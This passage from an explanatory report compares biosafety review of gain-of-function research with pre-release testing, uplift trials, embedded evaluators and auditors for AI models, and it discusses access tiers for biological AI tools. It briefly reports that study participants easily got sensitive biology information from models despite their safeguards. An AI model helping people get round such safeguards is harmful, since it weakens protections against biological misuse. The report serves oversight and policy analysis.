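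They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They took the chance that an infection would start a pandemic from published outbreak models, which gave a range of 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year of starting a pandemic. Multiplying that by the possible death toll of a flu pandemic gave between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

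Ron Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015, estimating that research like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 3 in 100 billion a year, between three million and thirty million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. With their death tolls, his estimate implies well under one expected death a year.

The two sides broadly agreed on the structure of the calculation but used different inputs. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated a flu laboratory as a typical high-containment laboratory. Fouchier objected that none of the recorded infections had involved a virus, and that his laboratory took precautions that many others did not, including vaccinating its staff and having antiviral drugs and isolation ready for anyone exposed. Some of these precautions make an infection less likely and others make it less likely to spread, so multiplying their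 effects together produces a very small estimate of the risk.

The accident record can't support a figure as low as Fouchier's, though he was right that a general average is a poor guide to one unusually careful laboratory. When an event has not happened in 2,000 laboratory-years of observation, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% a year. That is close to the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used, and the true upper limit is higher still, because many of the laboratories observed did not work with viruses. Any lower estimate has to rely on assumptions about how well the precautions work.

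Multiplying the reductions also assumes that precautions fail independently, which they often don't. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take the antiviral drug nor go into isolation.

A reader who mostly trusts Fouchier should still estimate a much higher risk than he does. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that his figure is right and a 1% chance that the right figure is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, 1 in 10,000 a year. Her overall estimate is then about 1 in a million a year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. For very rare disasters, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the calculated probability.

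### The harm that a model adds

Gryphon compared modified viruses with natural ones, and people who assess AI models make a similar comparison when they estimate marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model adds no marginal risk if it only gives an attacker the same help as a search engine. The 2014 guide's question about novelty served the same purpose.

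The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives marginal risk as its scope. It is the second draft of voluntary guidance from the institute, which is part of NIST, the American standards agency. The draft's seven objectives are to identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards, and disclose how the developer managed the risk.

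The institute acknowledges that the risk of misuse is hard to measure. Causing serious harm usually takes a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may need materials or equipment that other controls already keep from them, or they may have better tools than the model. A developer can't easily imitate an attacker's resources and patience, and a fully realistic test might be dangerous or unethical. Results on one task may also not predict results on another that looks similar.

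Whether a new model seems to add significant risk can depend on the baseline. If a developer compares each model with the best ones already available, it may never find a significant marginal risk, even if ten small increases in a row add up to a large one. Anthropic avoids this problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools of 2023. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year, because an attacker refused by one company can turn to whatever else is available now. A developer could report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to show how much the danger has grown and the current one to show what withholding the new model would achieve.

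### Uplift trials

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is an uplift trial, in which some people do a task with a model and others do it without one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

The study used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the most complex. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between access to language models and access to only the internet. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer computer tasks. Most of these 47 did one task, either with or without models.

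Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model or consult colleagues. The participants also knew which condition they were in, and the first group was small. Other details suggest the study understates the effect. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also dated from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

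A much larger study found less uplift. Gupta and colleagues analysed work from 527 non-experts, who planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with or without an unreleased model. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likely success without knowing which had involved the model. The team had decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

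Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological risk and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limit. Biology showed the least improvement of the four, yet experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biology plans they examined as containing expert-level instruction. A model can therefore give expert-level advice without making the resulting plan much more likely to work.

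The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to biology problems, while Amazon's researchers asked experts to judge whole plans, in which a good answer at one stage may not make up for a mistake at another. Amazon's researchers also set a strict standard, under which they found material uplift only if the model helped with both new and revised plans.

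Neither result gives a reviewer the probability needed for a risk-benefit assessment, because the trials estimate how much a model multiplies the risk but not how large the risk was before. Quadrupling a one-in-a-million chance that somebody causes a disaster makes it four in a million, but if the chance was already 1%, it becomes 4%, and almost nobody would release the model. Even the multiplier rests on expert opinion about what would have happened, since, as Gupta and colleagues point out, nobody can carry out the plans to see whether they work.

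The trials also measure only harm. A complete assessment would need similar evidence about benefits, such as how much faster a vaccine laboratory works with the model than without it. In biology, the reviewers' experience was mostly with benefits, but AI developers have put more effort into measuring dangerous abilities than benefits.

### When the tests run out

Anthropic ran trials before deciding what to do with Claude Mythos Preview. In one, PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody met the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result, which was fewer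 than 1.8 errors.

These groups are small, so their results can be noisy. In an earlier trial, for example, users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results.

Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they soon become saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores stop being informative. On a set of virology questions involving images, Mythos scored 0.574 against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic omitted from its report the biological and chemical tests that an earlier model had saturated. Although a low score on such a test was good evidence that a model was safe in that respect, a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the test may cover only the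 easier part of what an attacker would have to do.

Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests. The remaining methods, such as looking for trends in performance or collecting opinions from staff who had used the model, involve "more fundamental uncertainty". The company says its judgments about what models can do increasingly depend on subjective views. It also discovered oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

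In biology, the opinions came partly from more than a dozen outside experts, who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided to treat 4s from at least a third of the experts as a sign that the model might have reached Anthropic's higher threshold, for new weapons. Fixing that number in advance makes the judgment easier to check, but the judgment still depends on the opinions of specialists, who can disagree widely about the same project, as the iGEM reviewers did.

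Companies that can't tell whether a model is dangerous have mostly erred on the side of caution. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Under this approach, developers add safeguards unless they can show that a model is safe, so they don't need a precise probability of harm. This works well when the safeguard has few drawbacks. Withholding a useful model for years on the same grounds would have much larger drawbacks, and the developer would then need some idea of how large the risk was.

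### An invented example

An invented example shows how much depends on that. Suppose a developer can withhold a new model, offer it to vetted users, open it to the public through its own servers, or release the weights. The worst misuse would do 20,000 units of harm, in the same made-up units used for benefit. Wider release brings more benefit but also a higher chance of that misuse. The net value of each option is its benefit minus 20,000 times the probability of that misuse.

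| Option | Benefit | Added chance of misuse | Expected loss | Net value | Net value if the chances are ten times lower | Net value if they are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 10 | 0.01% | 2 | 8 | 9.8 | -10 |
| Public access | 60 | 0.1% | 20 | 40 | 58 | -140 |
| Open weights | 100 | 1% | 200 | -100 | 80 | -1,900 |

With the original figures, public access is the best choice. If the developer has overestimated every probability by a factor of ten, it should release the weights. If it has underestimated them by a factor of ten, it should withhold the model.

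Open weights are best if the true probabilities are less than about 0.22 times the original ones. Public access is best from there up to about 2.8 times, vetted access from 2.8 to 5 times, and withholding beyond that. An increase of about 23-fold in the probabilities is therefore enough to move the best choice from open weights to withholding, while Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of millions.

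Uncertainty about the probabilities can also change which option is best, even when the developer's middle estimate stays the same. Suppose the developer thinks the original, lower and higher probabilities are equally likely, and averages the three net values for each option. Vetted access is now the best choice at 2.6, compared with -14 for public access and -640 for open weights. The averages fall because the bad case lowers net value far more than the good case raises it. A developer who uses only its middle estimate will therefore tend to release too widely.

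If the developer could find out which of the three cases was true before choosing, it would open public access in the first, release the weights in the second and withhold the model in the third. That would be worth 40 on average, compared with 2.6 for the best choice it could make without knowing. In this example, the developer therefore has a good reason to pay for better tests and to begin with a form of access that it can still withdraw.

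### What the form is still good for

Someone who wants a particular decision can usually find probabilities that support it, and a table with decimals may make the result look more certain than it is. This is a good reason not to base the decision on the final number alone, but the estimates are still worth including. Because Lipsitch and Fouchier both wrote down their inputs, other people could see that they disagreed about the safety of the research because they differed on which laboratories to count and how far to trust the precautions. Those people could then ask for better records of laboratory accidents.

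A template is also more reliable for comparing versions of one project than for judging the project as a whole. Reviewers can be confident that using a weakened strain would make an experiment much less risky, even if they don't know whether the original risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion. If the weakened strain would answer the scientific question equally well, they should ask for it whichever figure is right. Much of the practical value of review probably comes from such changes, which don't require weighing risks against benefits.

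For the decisions that remain, reviewers can ask what level of risk would change the decision. The developer in the example doesn't know the true probability of misuse, but it can state that public access stops being the best choice once the probabilities are nearly three times its estimate. An outsider can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible, which is easier than estimating a probability from nothing. An error that large is clearly plausible in this case, but a reviewer who saw only the net value of 40 would not have known that.

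## Review by a body outside the institution

A university committee sends its assessment to a reviewer outside the university. Since 2014 that reviewer has been, in turn, the agency that funded the research, a panel in the federal health department and, on paper, a single independent board for the whole government. AI developers also have outside reviewers, but the developers mostly choose whether to allow a review and what to show the reviewers.

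### The projects caught by the 2014 pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited recent safety lapses at government laboratories as background. The pause had no end date because the government meant to keep it in place until a new policy was ready.

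NIH searched its own grants and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service. No outside body chose the projects. The letters asked scientists to work out whether the pause applied to them, and ASPR said at the time that the number might change as NIH discussed individual experiments with them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later put it at 21.

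NIH then began to make exceptions. Donald McNeil reported in *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (*The New York Times*, 2017) that the agency had let 10 of the 21 projects go ahead during the pause, five on flu and five on MERS. So the agency that funded the projects exempted nearly half of them before the new review existed. *Discover* reported that the government was still holding up some of the other flu and MERS studies after the pause ended in December 2017.

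The pause may also have missed work it should have covered. NIH funded a study of modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics have argued that both the pause and the 2017 framework should have applied to it. Others reply that the changes did not make the virus more transmissible, since the original could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. It was judging its own grant, and no one outside the agency was responsible for checking the decision.

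### Four projects in seven years

During the pause, the government commissioned the Gryphon assessment and developed a replacement policy. The 2017 framework, known as P3CO, added a review panel. A funding agency in the health department first asked whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could probably spread out of control and cause serious illness or death. If so, the agency referred the proposal to reviewers from several disciplines, coordinated by ASPR. They considered the risks, the benefits and whether the researchers could do the work safely, then gave the agency non-binding advice.

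Few cases got that far. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists four.

| Referred | Project | Panel's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | A network of flu research centres | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable | NIH funded the rest |
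| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen part not acceptable | NIH funded nothing |

The two projects the panel accepted had passed scientific review in 2013 but lost their funding for gain-of-function work during the pause, so their researchers waited more than four years for permission. The panel found that no safer method would answer the researchers' questions equally well, and the changes it recommended became conditions of the grants.

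The panel objected to parts of half the projects it reviewed, so its approval was not automatic. But its four cases are weak evidence of how well the framework caught dangerous work, because the funding agencies decided which projects the panel saw. NIH officials told GAO that from late 2017 to mid-2024 the agency supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the DURC list. Most of those did not involve enhancing a pandemic pathogen, so the comparison is loose, but it does show how small a share of projects reached the panel.

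Scientists could also avoid the panel. When a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute thought that a proposal needed the department's review, the researchers could accept the review, remove or change the work that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Anyone facing a slow review by an unnamed panel had a good reason to change the experiment. Prompting such changes may have been the framework's largest effect, and may well have been a good one, but the record of four cases doesn't include them.

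The White House wrote its 2017 guidance for every agency that might fund such research, but only the health department set up a review.

### The complaints about secrecy

The public learned little about how the panel reached its first two approvals. In February 2019 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had calculated the risk of a laboratory pandemic five years earlier, published *The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about* in *The Washington Post*. They argued that outsiders could not judge whether the review had been rigorous because the deliberations were closed.

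Government auditors later made similar criticisms. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the policy left unclear how the department actually reviewed and approved proposals. GAO measured the framework against five features of good oversight, which it had developed for fields such as nuclear safety, where accidents are rare but can be terrible:

- the ability to carry out reviews
- transparency
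- technical expertise
- independence from those under review
- the authority to enforce the rules

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, two of GAO's recommendations directly concerned the framework. GAO wanted the department to define "reasonably anticipated" so that agencies would refer the same kinds of project. It also wanted the department to give researchers, Congress and the public information on who took part in the reviews, what they knew about the subject and how they applied the criteria.

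The department had done neither by December 2025, nearly three years later, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The report also found that the department already compiled much of the missing information and sent it to other parts of the government. In December 2024, for example, it told a White House security adviser what risks reviewers had found in dual-use projects and what precautions had been taken. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were willing to release at least general information, such as how many projects their agencies had turned down because of risk.

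Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a dangerous proposal could itself be an information hazard, but the totals that GAO asked for carry no such risk. Under its own rule, ASPR also publishes nothing about the 2024 proposal, because the government did not fund it. Scientists can therefore study the two experiments that the panel accepted but not the one that NIH rejected outright, which is the most useful case. Since June 2025, NIH has expected universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees online, so local committees now have to explain their decisions in more detail than the federal panel ever did.

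### One board for the whole government

The July 2026 policy replaces the panel with an independent third-party review body, the outside board described in earlier sections. The board will serve every federal agency that funds life-science research. Its members will be officials and specialists from more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The U.S. government has not set the number of members, but the board must name them and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share what they know with the board. This should help with the lack of knowledge about real threats that troubled biosafety officers in Reno.

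An outside body's decisions will depend heavily on who sits on it. When GAO interviewed eight specialists for its 2026 report, seven agreed that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. A board drawn from one side of that split would see far more benefit in a typical proposal than a board drawn from the other.

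The board has 90 days from receiving the papers to make its recommendation, "to the extent practicable", and 30 days in an expedited case. An agency head who wants an expedited review must first consult the White House science director and the national security adviser.

Funding agencies must also send the board scientists' written statements about whether their work falls under the policy. Each year the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements that say the work does not. These audits are the policy's main check on letting scientists decide for themselves whether they need review. If the board audits the full 25%, it has a one in four chance of picking any given false statement, and a 68% chance of picking at least one of four from the same laboratory (1 − 0.75⁴). But the policy sets no minimum audit rate, and an auditor may read a false statement without seeing what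 is wrong with it.

The board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without secrets or sensitive details. In a separate summary, the U.S. government describes the board as "public-facing". If the report gives reasons as well as totals, it will go well beyond what the P3CO panel offered.

Funding agencies set up the board, decide which proposals are promising enough to refer to it, and make the funding decision after hearing its advice. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, was therefore only partly right when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework. His remark appears in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. The policy does not specify what happens if an agency and the board disagree, but one of its tables allows potential DGOF research only "following review and recommendation"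 by the board, which suggests that an agency could not simply overrule a refusal.

### Whether the board exists

The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the board. (Huxiu gives 26 October, apparently counting from the policy's release on 28 July instead of its date of 20 July.) In early December there was still no public sign that the board was at work. ASPR was describing it in the future tense, had named no members and had listed no reviews for 2026.

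ASPR said that a federally funded research and development centre would administer the board, but had not said which one. These centres work mainly for the government, but a university, company or non-profit body manages them. This should put more distance between the reviewers and NIH than there was with the old panel.

The delay matters because it holds up older projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the government will lift the 2025 suspension only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review board is in place. The board does not exist yet, so a scientist whose project NIH has flagged cannot ask it for clearance.

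NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and has since suspended at least several more, according to Huxiu. About half of the 40 involved tuberculosis, which specialists don't normally consider a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The suspension of some of the other projects puzzled scientists even more, because those projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses themselves.

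Some of these projects may have contained an experiment that deserved closer review. The tuberculosis bacterium, for example, can become resistant to drugs, and resistance is one of the policy's seven outcomes. But a working review process separates such an experiment from the rest of the grant, as the P3CO panel did with the flu centres in 2019. The 2014 pause affected about half as many projects, and NIH began exempting some within months. By December 2026 the current suspension had lasted about a year and a half.

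Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Supporters of strict review can share his worry, because a rule that sends projects to a board effectively bans them while no board exists.

### Governments test AI models

Governments started testing AI models before release in 2024. That August, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' abilities in biology and hacking, among other areas, and published a report on each model after its release.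 *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) calls its findings preliminary and says the institutes had limited time and resources.

In these tests, as in the P3CO panel's work, outsiders examine a case and somebody else decides. But the P3CO panel advised a government agency that could withhold funding, while the institutes advise the company that wants to release the model. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on a voluntary mechanism, so it does not change that relationship.

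Private testers have the same problem. SecureBio, which builds tests of what AI models can do in biology, describes the current arrangements in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Some companies let independent evaluators examine their models for dangerous biological abilities, but how much the evaluators can see varies by developer, the company often decides what they may test, and nothing obliges it to act on the results.

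SecureBio considers Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview a success because selected companies and government agencies got early access and could fix weaknesses in their systems. But it calls that success ad hoc because it depended on one company's choice. The next episode went worse. When officials came to doubt the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company later suspended for a time, they raised their concerns in informal talks because no established process existed.

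SecureBio wants the federal government to require an independent biology test for any model it buys or uses. Developers who submit their models and fix what the testers find would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio would probably gain business from such a rule, so the proposal deserves scrutiny, though its description of the gaps is easy to check against the companies' own terms. Virginia is studying a weaker version. Under a 2026 law, a state commission must look into expert bodies that would check AI systems volunteered by their makers and give a seal of approval to those that pass.

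Evaluators also need access to a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio combines results from several biology tests into one index, and some newer models score lower on it than older ones from the same company. They score lower because their makers have added safeguards that lead the models to refuse more of the questions, not because the models have become less capable. An outside tester who can use only the public version will therefore measure the ability and the safeguards together, and won't know how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the safeguards.

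### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In the autumn of 2026 two companies went further and let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

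OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR again, as well as Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Asking for three weeks to repair a weakness would be ordinary good practice, but a delay of that length that happened to cover a product launch would defeat much of the purpose of independent assessment.

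METR's first large report from inside Anthropic showed both the uses and the limits of such access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR checked Anthropic's public risk report from August against internal evidence and said that it had understated the acceleration. Anthropic could not stop METR from saying this.

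But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a sound reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's interpretation, much as they had to trust the P3CO panel's, although in this case they know who the reviewers are and what they concluded.

### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

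The auditors are supposed to check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards, but those standards aren't due until 31 January 2027, about a month after the auditors start. University committees similarly lack guidance on the biology policy, but the auditors are in a worse position because most of their work is comparing practice with a standard. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. This is true in financial auditing too, but financial auditors have legal duties and regulators inspect them.

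### Who picks, who sees, who decides

The auditors' terms are still too vague to compare with the rest. The other arrangements differ mainly on five points.

| Review | Who picks the cases | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | How long it takes | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | NIH, from its own grants | NIH and the scientists | NIH | Up to three years, longer for some | The scope and the number of projects |
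| P3CO panel | The funding agency | The agency and an unnamed panel | The agency, after advice | At least months; funds followed the year after referral | Brief outcomes of four cases |
| 2026 board | The scientist, then the agency; the board may audit | A named board, with help from intelligence agencies | The agency, after a recommendation | 90 days, or 30 if expedited | Members' names and a yearly report |
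| Government tests of AI models | The company and the institute, by agreement | Government testers | The company | Whatever time is left before release | Sometimes a report, after release |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within its access | Six METR staff | The company | Continuous | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Each assessor and the company, by agreement | Four organisations, each within its scope | The company | Continuing, within each scope | Their reports, with redactions and possible delays |

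The 2026 board is, on paper, the strongest of the biology designs on nearly every point, but it is the only one with no track record. Among the AI arrangements, METR's position at Anthropic gives a reviewer the most freedom to investigate. It probably also gives a better view of the work than any federal biology panel has had, since those panels read documents that the applicants had written. The AI reviewers' main weakness is that the company that wants to sell the model always decides whether to release it.

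### Ninety days for a model

A 90-day review is a fairly minor delay for a biologist. It takes about 5% of the five years that a large NIH grant often runs, and the scientist has usually already waited months for a funding decision. The experiment will change little during the review.

A 90-day review is long compared with the time between AI model releases. Anthropic released Fable to the public about two months after it announced Mythos. If a 90-day review of Mythos had begun on the day of the announcement, it would still have been under way when Fable came out. For a developer that releases a model every four months, a 90-day hold would take up three-quarters of the time between releases.

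If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, reviewing it would be worth losing three months of sales. The company could reduce that loss by giving vetted users access during the review, or by asking for the review before training had finished. But a model keeps changing. Tests on an early version may not hold for the final one, and the company goes on adjusting the safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters. People can learn little from a single review about the model in use six months later. Such a review also comes too late to prevent any harm a model might do inside the company before release.

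Reviewers with continuous access can deal with most of this. They learn a company's systems before a decision is urgent, follow the same measurements across several models, and look at a new model while it is still in training. When the company proposes a release, they need to check only what has changed since they last looked, which might take only days. METR published its assessment of Anthropic three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. A 90-day review starting on the day of the announcement would have run until 13 January 2027.

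This arrangement also has drawbacks. People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do, a long-standing worry about resident bank examiners. But bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR depends on the company's goodwill for the access it needs. There are also few qualified assessors. METR already works inside both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the review of both companies' models.

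Continuous access also makes it easy never to reach a decision. An embedded assessor can keep reporting concerns while the company releases one model after another. The 90-day limit in biology at least forces the board to say yes or no to each project by a set date. A company could combine the two approaches by keeping assessors inside all year and giving them a short, fixed period before each major release to state publicly whether they object. Thirty days, the limit for an expedited case in biology, would be long enough for people who already knew the model. The company could still release the model over their public objection.

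## Access tiers for biological AI models and data

Outside testers working with Anthropic and OpenAI examine a handful of large general-purpose models. By comparison, there are more than a thousand biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences. Most come from universities, and few go through any safety review before release. In early 2026, biosecurity specialists proposed sorting these models and their training data into tiers, with stricter access conditions for the riskier ones. Their proposals draw on dual-use research review but would cover work done only on computers, which American policy mostly exempts.

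### How many models have a safeguard

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It reports a documented safeguard of any kind for only 3.2% of them. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose language models in the sample and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. Developers reported a risk assessment before release for 2.5% of all the models. In an earlier count, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 3% of 375 biological tools had safeguards.

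Epoch AI used language models to read published papers, so it may have missed safeguards that developers never wrote about. It also did not check whether the safeguards work. Most biological models could do little harm, so the low figure matters less than whether the dangerous models are among those without safeguards.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify dangerous biological AI tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They chose 57 tools to represent the state of the art and scored each on how much it could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was.

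RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. That share is partly a product of the method, since tools that anyone can download score higher for availability. The 57 were the most advanced tools, so the results are weak evidence about the other thousand or so.

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study, so any such list soon goes out of date. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will assess new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and give the details to trusted government users. Developers will get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result won't certify a tool as safe. Epoch AI removed the information on safeguards from its public database and asks people with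 a legitimate interest to apply for it. Both organisations thus manage access to their own findings, presumably because a list of dangerous models without safeguards would be an information hazard.

### NTI's four risk levels

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a plan for tiered access in January 2026. The plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity specialists.

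A developer first decides how risky the tool is. Carter and Butchello list possible kinds of misuse for each of eight types of tool, adapted from the RAND index, and the developer considers how far the tool could help with any of them. Three features can then raise the level:

- The developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data, which are scarce for pathogens.
- The model can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them.
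- The model works across many kinds of organism.

There is no formula for combining these. Carter and Butchello give one example for each level and say who should get access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
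| 2, low | A broad model trained on many kinds of protein or genome, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

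From level 2 upwards, users of a hosted model need to pass only the check that applies to the full model one level below. Developers can be less strict with a hosted model because they can watch for unusual queries, question heavy users and keep their filters in place.

The checks are cumulative. To show that users are identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the developer calls them or looks at official identification, and checks that they belong to the scientific community, for example through their publications. For a specific project, it also looks at grant documents or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order do more checks when a customer orders a risky sequence, because they supply physical material.

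At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users to pass the model on. A licence can't physically stop anyone from copying a file, so Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could let users work with the weights in a protected environment that prevents downloads.

Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access, and to pay for new hosting platforms, standard licences and better ways to check users. They want developers to consider risk before training a model, match access to the model's risk level and share what they learn. They want hosting services to apply clear and consistent criteria, monitor use, and make tools easy to find, compare and maintain. None of this is compulsory, though they want governments and funders to create incentives later.

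The university group that trains a model to design viral proteins would probably put the model at level 3 or 4, depending on the viruses and on whether the group tested the designs in a laboratory. It could then offer the model through a server to scientists who had identified themselves, instead of posting the weights.

However, the group would be assessing its own work. Carter and Butchello say that a proper assessment needs people who understand weapons development and possible attackers, and that many developers have no access to such people. The organisations they interviewed had often judged risk case by case, with little guidance. The iGEM reviewers disagreed widely about the same projects, so two developers could easily put similar models at different levels.

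Some companies already offer two kinds of access, though safety is only one of their reasons. In May 2024, Google DeepMind opened a web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules. Six months later it released the code and let researchers request the weights if they could show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. This requirement protects the company's business but is a weak test of whether a user is safe, because it excludes drug companies with excellent security and may admit careless university laboratories.

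### Leaving viruses out of the training data

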